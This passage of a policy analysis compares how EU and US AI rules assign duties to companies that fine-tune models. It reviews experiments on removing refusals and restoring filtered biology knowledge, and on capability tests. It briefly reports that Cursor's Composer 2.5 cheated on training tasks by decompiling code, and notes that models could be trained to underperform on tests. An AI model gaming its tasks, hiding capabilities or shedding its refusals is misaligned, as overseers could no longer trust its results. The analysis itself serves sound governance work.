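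An approval system needs a rule on modification more urgently than a reporting system does. If someone fine-tunes an approved model, either the approval covers the new version or the modifier has to apply again. Covering every version would let modifiers add dangerous abilities to an approved model, while covering none would require thousands of applications. Schiff's description of the bill leaves unclear which modified versions an approval would cover.

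The SAFE AI Act is at an earlier stage. Representatives Sara Jacobs, Celeste Maloy and Don Beyer published an outline on 19 November 2026 and were still asking for comments on the legislative text. *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (2026), from Jacobs's office, lists safety frameworks, incident reports, civil penalties and emergency powers over dangerous models, but does not mention fine-tuning or derived models. Transformer adds that the proposal would make developers liable for their models' unintended actions against third parties. If that provision survives, the definition of a developer will matter a great deal to modifiers, because an injured person would have to decide whether to sue the company that trained the model or the one that changed it.

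### The results side by side

The table gives the result for the firm that adds 10^25 FLOP to an open-weight model trained with 2 × 10^26 FLOP. The fourth column shows how much compute the firm would have to use itself before becoming responsible, assuming it has no other large training runs.

| Rule | Does the modified model fall under it? | Who answers for the modified model? | Firm's own compute needed | Is there a presumption to rebut? |
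|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, with the Commission's guidelines | Yes, the total is above 10^25 | Nobody clearly, as the firm is not a provider | More than 6.7 × 10^25 | Yes, but only a provider can rebut it |
| SB 1047, final text (vetoed) | Yes, as a derivative | The original developer | 3 × 10^25 | No |
| SB 53 (in force) | Yes | Probably nobody | More than 10^26 | No |
| RAISE Act, December 2025 text | Probably | Nobody, as the firm has spent too little | About 7 × 10^25, or $100 million | No |
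| RAISE Act, March 2026 text | Yes | Probably nobody | Probably more than 10^26 | No |
| Export rule (withdrawn) | Probably not | Nobody; for controlled weights, the exporter | Unclear | No |
| FRONTIER Act, July 2026 text | Yes | Probably nobody | Probably more than 10^26 | No, and the government must justify emergency orders |
| MONITOR Act | Not yet clear | Not yet clear | Not yet clear | Not yet clear |
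| SAFE AI Act | No legislative text yet | No legislative text yet | No legislative text yet | No legislative text yet |

Only SB 1047 makes anyone responsible for this model. This matters because a firm could change a model considerably with $14 million of training.

The EU result also depends on what the firm knows. If the firm could neither find out nor estimate the base model's compute, the Commission's fallback threshold of about 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP would apply, and the firm would become the provider of a systemic-risk model. Its status under SB 53 does not depend on that knowledge. As long as the firm uses less than 10^26 FLOP itself, it can be fairly sure it is not a frontier developer, whatever the original developer did.

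The difference between the two systems is larger when the base model is smaller. Suppose the original developer used 6 × 10^25 FLOP and the firm added the same amount, at a cost of about $83 million. In the EU, the firm is a provider because it used 100% of the base model's compute, so it must notify the Commission and can try to rebut the presumption. In California, the total of 1.2 × 10^26 FLOP makes the result a frontier model, but neither company is its frontier developer because neither used more than 10^26 FLOP. SB 1047 might not have covered the firm either, because its fine-tuning rule applied only to covered base models. According to Mowshowitz, the $100 million threshold counted a developer's own fine-tuning costs, and this firm's would have been too low.

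The gap in California's law can also grow with each company that modifies the model. Under the EU's one-third test, two successive modifiers can together add less than 80% to the original compute without either becoming a provider. In California, each modifier can add almost 10^26 FLOP. If a third company added 9 × 10^25 FLOP to the firm's version, the total would reach 2.1 × 10^26, the same as in the first example, but no original developer would have duties for the base model.

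## How well does compute share track a change in dangerous capability?

The EU's one-third test and the American thresholds for modifiers are both based on the assumption that a modification using little compute changes a model's dangers only a little. The European Commission also assumes that a modification using more than a third of the original model's training compute changes the model significantly. Its guidelines cite no experiments for either assumption.

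Pacchiardi, Burden and colleagues (2025), outside experts working for the Commission's research service, were more doubtful. In *A Framework to Categorise Modified General-Purpose AI Models as New Models*, they knew of no way to calculate the most that a given amount of fine-tuning could change a model's behaviour, and were sceptical that anyone would find one soon. They recommended experiments to relate measures such as compute and data to the resulting changes. Nobody appears to have published such a study for dangerous capabilities across the whole range, from a ten-thousandth of the base model's compute to several times as much, but some experiments cover parts of it.

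### Adding abilities, exposing them and removing refusals

Fine-tuning can make a model more dangerous by adding an ability, exposing one the base model already had, or removing refusals. A model trained on no virology cannot explain how to grow a pathogen, but further training may add that knowledge. A model that answers correctly once in a hundred attempts may become reliable with further training, and one that can answer but refuses may stop refusing.

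All of these changes raise the model's score on a test of pathogen knowledge, so the score alone is not enough to tell which change happened. The difference matters because the AI Act's presumption is about capabilities, and removing a refusal does not give a model new ones.

### OpenAI's worst-case test of gpt-oss

Before OpenAI released its gpt-oss models with open weights in August 2025, its researchers tried to make the larger one, gpt-oss-120b, as dangerous as they could. In *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025) imagined an attacker with technical skill, good data and a seven-figure dollar budget for chips, who could not afford to train a comparable model from scratch. They relied mainly on reinforcement learning with OpenAI's own training software and kept the resulting weights private.

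Removing refusals did little harm to the model's scores on general benchmarks such as GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions, while its refusal rate on unsafe prompts fell to nearly 0%.

For biology, the researchers also trained the model on specialist data and on using a web browser. The largest gain came on free-response questions about the stages of creating a biological threat. The released model scored about 0%, experts score roughly 20%, and the fine-tuned model scored higher than the experts. But the released model scored so low because it refused to answer, so the gain doesn't show how much expertise the training added. On tests where the released model seldom refused, the gains were smaller. The fine-tuned model also still fell short of experts at finding errors in laboratory protocols, even though the researchers had built training data for that task.

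The fine-tuned model was compared mainly with OpenAI's closed model o3. It beat o3 by one point on one of the four internal biology tests and did worse on the others. On four more tests, run with the non-profit SecureBio, it did about as well as o3 on average, and about 3 to 5 points better than DeepSeek's open-weight R1 with a browser. Wallace and colleagues attribute most of the improvement in biology to the removal of refusals and to the browser, and only part to added capability.

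In cybersecurity the training achieved very little. The researchers trained the model on 264 "capture the flag" challenges, puzzles in which the solver breaks into a deliberately vulnerable program to find a hidden string, and tested it on new, professional-level challenges that were harder. Its score rose slightly, but within the margin of error, and no model solved any of five simulated networks without hints. Other methods, such as training on successful solutions by a stronger model, added no more than four percentage points. The original model never refused these tasks, so removing refusals could not have raised its score. Most failures came from weak general skills, such as managing time and using tools, which OpenAI had already trained extensively.

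OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) reports that its Safety Advisory Group reviewed the tests and concluded that the model did not reach "High" capability in either field. In biology, "High" means giving novices meaningful help in creating known threats. OpenAI was judging a product it wanted to release, but its comparison with other open-weight models was cautious in one respect, because it did not fine-tune those models and so made gpt-oss look relatively more dangerous. The researchers also acknowledge that their training dataset was small, that their tools were simple, and that an attacker might gain more by first training the model on the biology documents OpenAI had filtered out.

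The assumed budget allows a rough estimate of whether this attacker would cross the one-third threshold. To estimate the cost of reinforcement learning, the research group Epoch AI assumes that chips average 5% to 20% of their peak speed. At those rates, on chips that peak at about 10^15 FLOP per second and rent for $2 an hour, $1 million buys between 9 × 10^22 and 3.6 × 10^23 FLOP, and $9 million buys at most 3.2 × 10^24. If the base model took 10^25 FLOP or more to train, even the $9 million attack uses less than a third of that. An attacker of this kind would not notify the European Commission anyway, so this matters mainly to base developers, who can test such an attack on their own models before release.

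The weak result in cybersecurity may not apply to newer models. In October 2026, Epoch AI's *Data Insights* put the best open-weight model only 6 to 7 months behind the best closed ones in cyber capability. If poor general skills held gpt-oss back in 2025, a modifier starting from a more capable base could gain more from the same 264 challenges. Wallace and colleagues similarly warned that even small open models might eventually reach the "High" level.

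### Knowledge that the base model never had

Exposing an ability takes much less compute than adding one, at least in the best experiment on this point. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) trained several 6.9-billion-parameter models on 550 billion tokens each. For some models, they first filtered out biology documents that could help someone make a weapon. The stricter filter removed about 8% to 9% of the documents, used less than 1% of the training compute and caused no visible loss of unrelated abilities.

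The researchers then tried to teach the filtered models the missing knowledge by fine-tuning them on 305 million tokens of relevant scientific text over 10,000 steps. The effect of the filtering largely held, even though this was more than ten times as much fine-tuning as the best existing safeguards had withstood. Those safeguards suppress knowledge after a model has learned it, and according to O'Brien and colleagues, attackers can consistently undo them within several hundred steps. Three hundred steps of the size used here cover about 10 million tokens, or 0.002% of the tokens in the original training.

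The 305 million tokens were about 0.055% of the original training, roughly 600 times less than a third. The study therefore supports the view that small modifications add little new knowledge, but it does not show how large a modification must be before that stops being true. A modifier might need 1%, 10% or 100% of the original compute to restore the missing biology.

The experiment also illustrates why compute may be the wrong measure in such cases. The fine-tuning ran for 17 hours on two chips, which would cost less than $100 at $2 per chip-hour. At the same speed, a modifier could reach the one-third threshold for about $41,000, but would run short of text before money. The data set has about 150 million tokens, and the fine-tuning went through it twice. A third of the original training is 183 billion tokens, about 1,200 times the size of the data set. O'Brien and colleagues report that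 the data and accompanying tests cost over $200,000 to make. A modifier who trains a model only on a narrow, dangerous subject is therefore unlikely to reach the threshold, whatever the model learns.

Modifiers can also weaken a safeguard by accident. When the researchers fine-tuned the models on ordinary encyclopedia text, the filtered models gained no knowledge of weapons-related biology. But one of the safeguards applied after training, which scrambles a model's internal handling of a subject, quickly stopped working. A company that fine-tunes a model on its own harmless documents could unknowingly do the same, using a tiny fraction of the original compute.

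Filtering also has limits. The filtered models answered well when the researchers gave them a passage containing the answer, so a model with a search tool may not need the knowledge in its weights. O'Brien and colleagues point out that a person could use the same search tool without the model. The models were also small, weak for their size and not trained as chatbots, and the tests measured knowledge of biology rather than practical skill. OpenAI's experience suggests that a partial filter achieves less. The company roughly halved the share of several biology data sets in gpt-oss's pre-training, yet the model did about as well on biology as o4-mini, which had no such reduction.

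### Can reinforcement learning add abilities?

With reinforcement learning, it is harder to tell whether training adds a capability or exposes one the model already had. The model learns from its own attempts, so it can only get better at things it sometimes does already. Some researchers therefore argue that reinforcement learning mostly makes a model more likely to give good answers it could already produce.

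One way to test whether training added new abilities is to compare a model's average score with its "best-of-K" score, which counts a task as solved if any of K attempts succeeds. If training only made the model choose known solutions more often, the average would rise and the best-of-K score would stay flat. The *Composer 2 Technical Report* shows both scores rising throughout Cursor's reinforcement learning, on tasks the model had not trained on. The Cursor team concludes that the training expanded the range of problems the model could solve.

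That is good evidence of a real gain, but it does not fully separate the two effects. Suppose a model solves a task once in 10,000 attempts before training and once in two afterwards. With K at 10, its best-of-K score on that task goes from almost zero to almost one, although the model could already solve the task occasionally. OpenAI's researchers met the same difficulty when they estimated that gpt-oss would need about 367 attempts per challenge to solve 75% of the professional cybersecurity challenges. Whether the model "has" that ability depends on whether an attacker can make 367 attempts, which may be easy when searching public code for flaws and risky when breaking into a monitored live system.

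Other work suggests that large pre-trained models have many abilities that are easy to bring out. *Neural Thickets* (2026) argues that "diverse task experts are dense around pretrained weights", meaning that small changes to a pre-trained model's weights can produce good specialists in many tasks. DeepSeek's distillation results are consistent with this, since a modest amount of training on a teacher model's answers brought a smaller model close to its teacher in school mathematics. Neither result concerns dangerous abilities.

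*AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining* (Davidson, Denain and colleagues, 2023) estimates how much extra training compute would have produced the same gains as fine-tuning, tools and prompting. On the benchmarks where they helped, most of the techniques surveyed were equivalent to more than five times the original training compute, while fine-tuning typically used less than 1% of it. The estimates come from other people's results on models that are now old, and the gains were often confined to one kind of task. Some of the techniques, such as asking a model to reason step by step, involved no training, so no test based on modification compute could have detected them.

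Cursor's work also provides some evidence that more compute brings more capability. The company gave three versions of a smaller model different amounts of further pre-training on code, then the same reinforcement learning. The better a version had become at predicting code, the more reward it earned afterwards. For Composer 2 itself, Cursor reports that prediction error fell "log-linearly", which presumably means in proportion to the logarithm of the amount of training. If dangerous abilities grew the same way, going from 1% to 3% of the base model's compute would add about as much as going from 10% to 30%, and this pattern would give no reason to set a threshold at a third rather than a thirtieth.

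### What a presumption about capability should catch

The table summarises the evidence by effect. The compute figures come from particular experiments and could differ greatly for other models.

| Effect of the modification | Compute needed, relative to the base model | Does the one-third test detect it? | Which model should the presumption cover? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Removing refusals | Apparently very little | No | The base model, tested without its refusals |
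| Exposing an existing ability | As little as 0.002% for suppressed knowledge | Rarely | The base model, tested after some fine-tuning |
| Adding a new ability | More than 0.055% for filtered biology knowledge | Only if the modification is very large | The modified model |

A presumption of dangerous capability should cover new abilities in the modified model, because the original developer could not have found them by testing the base model. Abilities that a little training exposes belong to the base model. If the presumption applied to the modified model because of those abilities, the regulator would be examining a model that thousands of people could already have made.

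Removing a model's refusals does not change its capabilities. The European Commission ignores safeguards when a provider tries to rebut the presumption, so to be consistent it should probably also ignore their removal when assessing what a model can do. But removing refusals increases the risk to the public, which is why the Commission mentions systemic risk separately in its broader test of significant change.

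The experiments also bear on inheritance, the rule that a heavily modified systemic-risk model is presumed to have high-impact capabilities, as its base model is. Light modifications usually leave a model's general abilities intact. OpenAI's researchers removed refusals without a loss on general benchmarks, and a few hundred million tokens of fine-tuning cannot plausibly erase what a model learned from trillions. So the presumption is most likely to be true of lightly modified models, but under the guidelines a modifier inherits it only after becoming a provider, which usually requires a heavy modification. Somebody who used 40% of the original compute to narrow a model has a better argument against the presumption than somebody who used 0.01%, but the presumption applies only to the first. The rule still makes sense as a way to assign work, since heavy modifiers can afford to test their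 models and their changes are the least predictable.

### The growth of post-training

Training after pre-training was a minor cost when Davidson and colleagues wrote in 2023, but that has changed. According to the analysis firm SemiAnalysis, OpenAI built its o1, o3 and GPT-5 series on the same base model, GPT-4o, and for 18 months all the gains in its flagship models came from post-training and more compute for reinforcement learning. If so, the European Commission's rule that versions from one pre-training run are a single model would count GPT-4o and GPT-5 as the same model, so a model could change a great deal without becoming a new one under that rule.

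Cursor's figures are the most precise because it has published how compute was split between the base model and its own training. Digital Applied's *Post-Training Is the Moat* (2026), a consultancy's blog post, reports that Cursor spent more compute on reinforcement learning for Composer 1.5 than had gone into pre-training its base. The base's share of total compute was about a quarter for Composer 2 and 15% for Composer 2.5. Cursor's own compute therefore rose from somewhat more than the base model's to nearly six times as much.

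BestHub's *Cursor Returns with Composer 2.5* describes Cursor's chart for the model and reports that the 15% for the base consisted of 7.5% for Kimi K2 and 7.5% for K2.5. This implies that Cursor's figure for the base covers both stages. The higher estimate for Composer 2.5 is then the better one, with about 3.3 × 10^25 FLOP of Cursor's own compute and a total of about 3.9 × 10^25. BestHub is a minor outlet describing a picture, but its report is more credible because the equal shares match the separate estimate that each stage took about 2.9 × 10^24 FLOP.

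Cursor can use so much compute partly because reinforcement learning does not run out of data as quickly as ordinary fine-tuning. Cursor trained Composer 2.5 on 25 times as many synthetic tasks as Composer 2. In one type of task, an agent deletes a feature from a working program, and the model has to rebuild it until the program's tests pass. The Commission justified the one-third test partly on the grounds that a modifier above the threshold will probably have used a lot of data and so should have a copyright policy. That reason is weaker now that a modifier can cross the threshold largely by training on tasks it generated from existing code.

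The same training gives some support to the Commission's other reason, that the original developer cannot foresee what a large modification will do. Cursor reports that Composer 2.5 found unexpected ways to cheat on its tasks, and in one case decompiled Java code to reconstruct a program interface it was supposed to work out for itself. Moonshot, which trained the base model, could hardly have predicted that. Decompiling software is also a useful skill for an attacker, though the results Cursor reports are for software engineering, not attacks.

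The Commission expected few modifiers to cross the threshold at first, and nearly everyone who fine-tunes a model still stays below it. The first clear exception, Cursor's Composer 2, came eight months after the guidelines. The Commission may not have expected exceptions to be so far above the threshold. Cursor used three to six times the base model's compute, while a firm that trains a model on a billion tokens of its own documents uses about a ten-thousandth of it. Because so few companies fall in between, it matters less than it might seem whether the threshold is a tenth, a third or a half of the base model's compute.

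As developers do more post-training, the threshold also rises, so outsiders can change a model more without taking on any duties. Suppose a developer pre-trains a model with 6 × 10^24 FLOP and releases it. An outsider who modifies it becomes a provider above 2 × 10^24 FLOP. If the developer uses another 6 × 10^24 FLOP before release to update the weights through reinforcement learning, the base model's compute doubles, and the outsider's threshold doubles to 4 × 10^24 FLOP.

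The same amount of compute also doesn't produce the same change in every kind of training. Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *The Extreme Inefficiency of RL for Frontier Models* argues that reinforcement learning teaches a model much less per FLOP than pre-training does. In pre-training, each token can give the model up to about 16 bits of information, where one bit is the answer to a yes-or-no question. In reinforcement learning, the model may write hundreds of thousands of tokens and receive a single score, which doesn't show which steps were good or bad. Cursor describes the same problem and added written hints at particular steps to reduce it.

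On that argument, a modifier who spends 34% of the base model's compute on reinforcement learning may change the model less than one who spends 34% on further pre-training, though the one-third test treats them alike. The size of the difference is uncertain. Toby Ord estimates that it takes about 10,000 times more reinforcement learning to match the gain from letting a model use 100 times more compute when it answers. Epoch AI replies that the data on scaling reinforcement learning are thin and that the cost of reaching a given level of capability falls fast.

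### The case for counting compute

One practical advantage of compute over behavioural tests is that a modifier knows roughly how much it will use before training starts, because it has to reserve the chips. Nobody can test the modified model before it exists, and Pacchiardi and colleagues note that it is generally impossible to predict how training on new data will change a model before seeing the data. A rule that has to apply before training can therefore rely only on inputs such as compute and data.

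Proxies such as compute are also generally faster and cheaper to use than extensive testing, according to Pacchiardi and colleagues. OpenAI's study of gpt-oss needed specialist data, evaluation tools built up over several months, an outside partner and a team of researchers, and some of its results still had margins of error several percentage points wide. A ten-person firm could not do that for every model it fine-tunes, but it can multiply parameters by tokens in a minute. When the guidelines came out, a Commission spokesperson told The Stack that companies should find it fairly easy to assess whether the compute criterion covers their models.

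A compute figure is also harder to manipulate than a benchmark score, because chip rentals produce invoices. With a benchmark, a developer can choose a test that makes its model look safe, or train the model to do badly on a test that would reveal a dangerous capability.

This last advantage is weaker for reinforcement learning, because researchers disagree on how to count its compute. *Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training* (2026) counts about 10 operations per parameter for each token in the model's attempts: two to write the token, two to run an unmodified copy of the model for comparison and six to update the weights. *Neural Thickets* counts 8 for the same algorithm. If only the weight updates count, as the Commission's narrower definition of training compute suggests, the figure is 6.

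The choice of formula can decide who is a provider. The hypothetical model has 200 billion parameters and was trained with 1.2 × 10^25 FLOP. If a modifier's reinforcement learning covers 3 trillion tokens of attempts, the modification takes 3.6 × 10^24 FLOP at 6 operations per parameter per token, which is 30% of the original compute. At 8 operations it is 40%, and at 10 it is 50%. Even a careful modifier could fall on either side of the threshold, depending on the formula it used.

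The choice makes no difference for Cursor, which would exceed the threshold even if only the compute for updating weights counted. Under these formulas, 60% to 75% of the compute for reinforcement learning goes into updating weights. On the lowest estimate for Composer 2, 60% of Cursor's compute would be 5.4 × 10^24 FLOP, more than twice the threshold for K2.5.

Outsiders who want to check a modifier's figure face wider margins of error. Epoch AI assumes that chips run at 5% to 20% of their peak speed in reinforcement learning, so the same number of chip-hours could represent four times as much compute at the top of that range as at the bottom. For pre-training, the range is 15% to 35%. The Commission accepts errors of up to 30%, a limit that a modifier with good records can meet but an outsider often cannot.

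Compute can still serve as a first filter for identifying a few companies that should test their models. But it is a poor basis for concluding that everyone else's modifications are safe, since the modifications that use the least compute can remove refusals and expose abilities that the base developer never measured.

The compute figure would be more useful with a breakdown. Wilhelm (2026), in *Where Should RL Post-Training Compute Go?*, recommends reporting both the total and how it was divided, because the same number of FLOP can go to a larger model, longer training, more attempts at each problem or better feedback on them. A modifier that notifies the Commission already has to explain how it estimated its compute, so adding the breakdown would take almost no extra work. The Commission could then see whether the modifier had been training the model or mostly generating attempts.

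## What other tests could decide when a modified model is new?

Even with a detailed breakdown of a modifier's compute, a regulator would not know what the modified model can do. Researchers and lawyers have suggested measuring the model's behaviour, requiring the modifier to look for new risks, or borrowing a test from product law. Two hypothetical modifications of the 200-billion-parameter model trained with 1.2 × 10^25 FLOP show how these tests differ.

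In one case, a small firm fine-tunes the model on 300 million tokens of virology text, using 3.6 × 10^20 FLOP, or 0.003% of the original compute. The model's score on a test of 100 multiple-choice questions about dangerous viruses rises from 40 to 90, and little else changes. The fine-tuning experiments suggest that such a large gain from so little training would come mostly from knowledge the base model already had, but the firm's customers can use that knowledge whether or not it is new.

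In the other, a large company trains the model on 4 trillion tokens of everyday text in Europe's smaller languages, using 4.8 × 10^24 FLOP, or 40%. The training greatly improves the model's written Maltese and Irish but adds nothing to its knowledge of viruses.

The one-third test makes the second company a provider and leaves the first without duties, unless the Commission finds that the virology training changed the model significantly. For public safety, the duties should fall on the first company instead of the second.

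### Capability profiles

Pacchiardi and colleagues treat a modified model as new if it behaves differently enough from the original. They would measure this mainly with a capability profile, a short list of scores for general abilities. Burden, Pacchiardi and colleagues (2025) explain how to produce one in *A Framework for General-Purpose AI Model Categorisation*. They chose four abilities: finding relevant information, understanding and expressing ideas, generalising from examples, and reasoning with numbers and logic.

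The evaluator gives the model a large set of questions. Another language model has already rated how much of each ability each question requires, on a scale that starts at 0. To measure reasoning at level 3, the evaluator takes the questions that require level 3 reasoning and discards any that require more than level 3 of another ability, since the model might fail those for lack of the other ability. The model's score for reasoning is the level at which it succeeds half the time. The question set that Burden and colleagues recommend has 16,108 questions from 20 benchmarks, according to *Capabilities Ain't All You Need* (2026), and one pass through it measures every ability.

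The L1 distance between two profiles is the sum of the differences between their scores, ignoring whether each score went up or down. The scores in this table are invented.

| Ability | Base model | Virology model | Translation model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Finding relevant information | 4.0 | 4.0 | 4.1 |
| Understanding and expressing ideas | 4.2 | 4.2 | 4.6 |
| Generalising from examples | 3.9 | 4.0 | 4.0 |
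| Reasoning with numbers and logic | 3.8 | 3.8 | 3.8 |
| L1 distance from the base model | | 0.1 | 0.6 |

Real differences can be much larger. Burden and colleagues report average scores of 3.90 for OpenAI's GPT-4o and 5.33 for its o1. If each average covers four abilities, the L1 distance is at least 4 × 1.43, or about 5.7. SemiAnalysis reports that OpenAI built o1 on GPT-4o, so this may be roughly how much a leading laboratory's reinforcement learning can change a profile. The rating scale describes levels only up to 5, which o1 had passed by 2024, so measuring today's best models would require harder questions.

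Pacchiardi and colleagues prefer the L1 distance because it adds up over successive changes. Suppose firm A raises one ability by 0.3, and firm B then raises another by 0.4. The L1 distance from the original to the final model is 0.7, the sum of the two steps. The straight-line distance would be 0.5 and the largest single change 0.4, so both would understate the firms' combined change. The L1 distance would help with long chains of modifiers, which the one-third test handles badly, because a regulator could see both the total change and each firm's share of it.

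The distances add up only if no firm reverses another's work. If firm A raises reasoning by 0.3 and firm B lowers it by 0.3, each has made a change of 0.3 but the total is zero, which is reasonable because the final model is back where it started. Treating losses like gains is harder to defend. A badly quantised model that lost 0.3 on every ability would be twice as far from the original as the translation model, though it would probably be less dangerous.

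### Why a profile can miss a dangerous gain

The virology model's result on this measure barely changes because none of the four abilities is knowledge of a subject. The full method also scores knowledge of the natural sciences, and *General Scales Unlock AI Evaluation with Explanatory and Predictive Power* (2025) put Meta's Llama-3.1-405B at 4.3 on that score. Pacchiardi and colleagues leave such scores out to make the test easier to run, which they say causes a minor decrease in sensitivity. Putting natural science back would help only a little, because dangerous virology is a tiny part of it.

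The omission is partly deliberate. The authors recommend profiles for a regulator who wants a model to count as new when its behaviour changes across many tasks, not when it has only improved at a few. Profiles are a suitable way to decide whether a model is still the same general-purpose model, but a poor way to decide who should check for weapons risks.

Profiles also don't capture changes in what a model tends to do, such as whether it still refuses requests. Pacchiardi and colleagues suggest adding a profile of such tendencies but leave this to later work.

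### Comparing the answers one by one

The other behavioural measure that Pacchiardi and colleagues consider compares individual answers. Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, designed CAPA, short for "chance adjusted probabilistic agreement", to measure how similar two models' mistakes are:

CAPA = (A − E) / (1 − E)

A is the observed agreement. For each multiple-choice question, the evaluator multiplies the probabilities that the two models give to each option and adds up the products, then averages the result over all the questions. E is the agreement one would expect from two unrelated models of the same accuracy. If the models give the correct option average probabilities of p and q, and every question has n options, then

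E = pq + (1 − p)(1 − q) / (n − 1)

The first term is the chance that both models are right, and the second is the chance that both pick the same wrong option. Without this correction, any two accurate models would look alike because both are usually right. A CAPA of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means the models agree no more than unrelated ones would.

Suppose the base model and the virology model each get 80% of a general test right, with four options per question, and choose the same answer 95% of the time. E is about 0.65 and CAPA is about 0.86, so the models look very similar. On the virology test, where they score 40 and 90, they can agree on at most 50 of the 100 questions. E is 0.38, so CAPA is at most 0.19. (Both calculations use a simplified version that gives each model's chosen answer a probability of 1.)

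CAPA can therefore detect the virology training, but only if somebody uses a virology test. It also doesn't show the direction of the change. A firm that removed the model's virology knowledge, lowering its score from 90 to 40, would get the same 0.19.

The full version can also give two identical models a CAPA of zero. This happens when a model gives the right option a probability of 80% on every question and splits the rest evenly, because A and E are then both about 0.65. A regulator would therefore have to compare a modified model's score with the base model's score against itself, rather than with 1.

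Goel and colleagues found that language models used as judges gave higher marks to models that resembled the judges, even after allowing for accuracy. Pacchiardi and colleagues take this as a sign that agreement on individual answers is informative about behaviour more broadly. But the finding is about grading, and it does not show that CAPA would track danger.

They still prefer profiles, partly because the Act defines general-purpose models by the wide range of tasks they can do, and a broad measure fits that definition better. CAPA depends heavily on the choice of benchmark, and covering everything a general model does would take an impractical number of benchmarks. Profiles have also predicted performance on unfamiliar tasks, and the same test could help decide whether a model is general-purpose.

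### Thresholds and costs of behavioural tests

Pacchiardi and colleagues set no threshold for either measure. They consider it a policy choice, and they lacked data on how many modified models each possible threshold would cover. A model's answers can also vary between runs, so any threshold would have to exceed that random variation. According to the Joint Research Centre (2025), the Commission's research service, the collection containing their study informed the Commission's guidelines. The Commission nevertheless chose a test based on compute.

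The modifier would have to run these tests, since it is usually the only one with the modified model before release. It would need to question both models but wouldn't need the base model's weights. If each answer takes 2,000 tokens and a million tokens cost $10, putting all 16,108 questions to both models costs about $640. The original developer could halve the modifier's cost by publishing its own model's profile. The full version of CAPA also needs the probability each model assigns to each answer option, which an online service may not provide.

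This is far cheaper than OpenAI's tests of gpt-oss, partly because it uses existing questions about general abilities. A virology test is also cheap to run once written, but writing a good one takes experts. The questions would have to stay secret, or a modifier could train its model to get them wrong. Pacchiardi and colleagues expect that establishing a significant change in behaviour "may be moderately burdensome", unless experiments show that a simpler quantity predicts it well.

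Another study in the Joint Research Centre collection, on identifying systemic risk, fits the virology case better. It combines general capability tests with safety benchmarks for particular dangers, including biological weapons and cyberattacks. To control costs, it reserves the expensive tests for models that are above a capability threshold or meant for high-risk fields. The base model would probably be above the threshold, but a regulator using this approach for modified models would still have to decide whether every firm that fine-tunes such a model must pay for the tests.

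### Compute plus a search for new risks

Hacker and Holweg consider two simpler rules before proposing their own. One would treat every fine-tuning as substantial unless thorough tests showed that the risks had not changed. They think this fits the Act's logic but would overburden small firms. They reject the other, which would rely on compute alone, because small changes can have large effects.

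One proposed compromise keeps the one-third compute threshold and adds "consequence scanning", a structured search for harm in which the modifier considers its data and intended use and asks who could be harmed and how. The search is related to a method engineers use to list the ways a product could fail and rank them by severity, likelihood and how hard they are to detect. A modifier that crosses the threshold or finds a major risk becomes a provider unless it produces extensive evidence to the contrary.

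For example, they expect training on well-curated industrial data to raise few concerns, while training on data from a source known for hate speech would make the modifier a provider even at a tiny fraction of the compute. Changing the weights to disable refusals would normally also make the modifier a provider.

This test gives sensible results for both hypothetical models. The virology firm becomes a provider because of the data it used, and it takes on the systemic-risk duties because the danger is systemic. The translation company becomes a provider because of the amount of compute it used, but it has only the ordinary duties if it has not changed any systemic risk.

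The scan can find only risks that the modifier can foresee. Hacker and Holweg themselves cite research showing that narrow fine-tuning can make a model misbehave in unrelated ways, and the encyclopedia text that disabled a safeguard in O'Brien and colleagues' experiment would have passed almost any scan. The modifier also decides for itself whether the risk is major. The virology firm could describe its product as a tool for vaccine research and conclude, perhaps sincerely, that the risk is not major. Because the firm would then have no duties as a provider, a regulator might never see that conclusion.

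Some of their criteria are also hard to apply to general-purpose models. They would treat a change as insubstantial if it reduced several risks and increased only one, as long as the reduced risks mattered most for the model's intended purpose. A general-purpose model has no single intended purpose, so the virology firm might argue that fewer factual errors outweigh one new danger. They would also count some changes that leave the weights alone as substantial, such as connecting a model to a nuclear agency's documents. A firm that did this would become a model provider without changing the model, although they limit this rule to potentially catastrophic cases.

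The scan would take a small firm a few days of staff time and needs no access to the base model. Testing takes more resources. For models tuned on human ratings, Hacker and Holweg would treat the modifier as a provider unless the modifier shows that the risks have stayed stable, which could affect many small firms that tune chatbots on customer feedback. They recommend running the same tests on the original and modified models, so the modifier needs continued access to the original. Hosted models can change or disappear, so Hacker and Holweg propose a voluntary repository where developers would deposit reference versions.

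They would also soften the consequences. Under the present rules, a modifier has either all of a provider's duties or none. Under their proposal, a firm making a substantial modification would carry out a proportionate risk evaluation before release, while one making a minor modification would only scan, keep records and answer for any harm under ordinary liability law. Small firms could use templates and codes of conduct. Still, thousands of firms that have no duties under the Commission's approach would have some paperwork.

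### New provider, new manufacturer

Hacker and Holweg argue that anyone who becomes a new provider under the AI Act should automatically count as a new manufacturer under the revised Product Liability Directive, which member states must write into national law by December 2026. Under the directive, a person counts as a manufacturer if they substantially modify a product outside the original manufacturer's control and then make it available. The directive refers to the relevant product safety rules to define "substantially". Hacker and Holweg think the AI Act supplies those rules for AI, so the same definition should apply under both laws.

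A company would then need to settle its status only once. Comparing the original and modified models would also help decide who is liable. The modifier is responsible if only the modified model gives the harmful answer, and the original developer is also responsible if both models give it. The modifier is not liable for defects in parts it did not touch, though it is unclear what counts as untouched when training has adjusted every weight.

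A modifier that becomes a provider should also count as a manufacturer, but a modifier should not have to be a provider to count as one. Hacker and Holweg call the link between the two statuses "one-to-one", but they also accept that a modifier could be a manufacturer without being a provider. If only providers counted as manufacturers, a person injured through the virology model might have no claim under the one-third test against the firm that trained it. Either way, the directive covers only death, injury and damage to consumers' property or data, so victims of discrimination or defamation must rely on national law.

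### Substantial modification in product law

If a workshop fits a stronger motor to a saw and sells it, EU product law may treat the result as a new saw. According to CERRE, the Commission's Blue Guide looks for three things:

- The change goes beyond what the original risk assessment foresaw in the product's performance, purpose or type.
- The nature of the hazard has changed or the level of risk has risen.
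- Somebody makes the product available.

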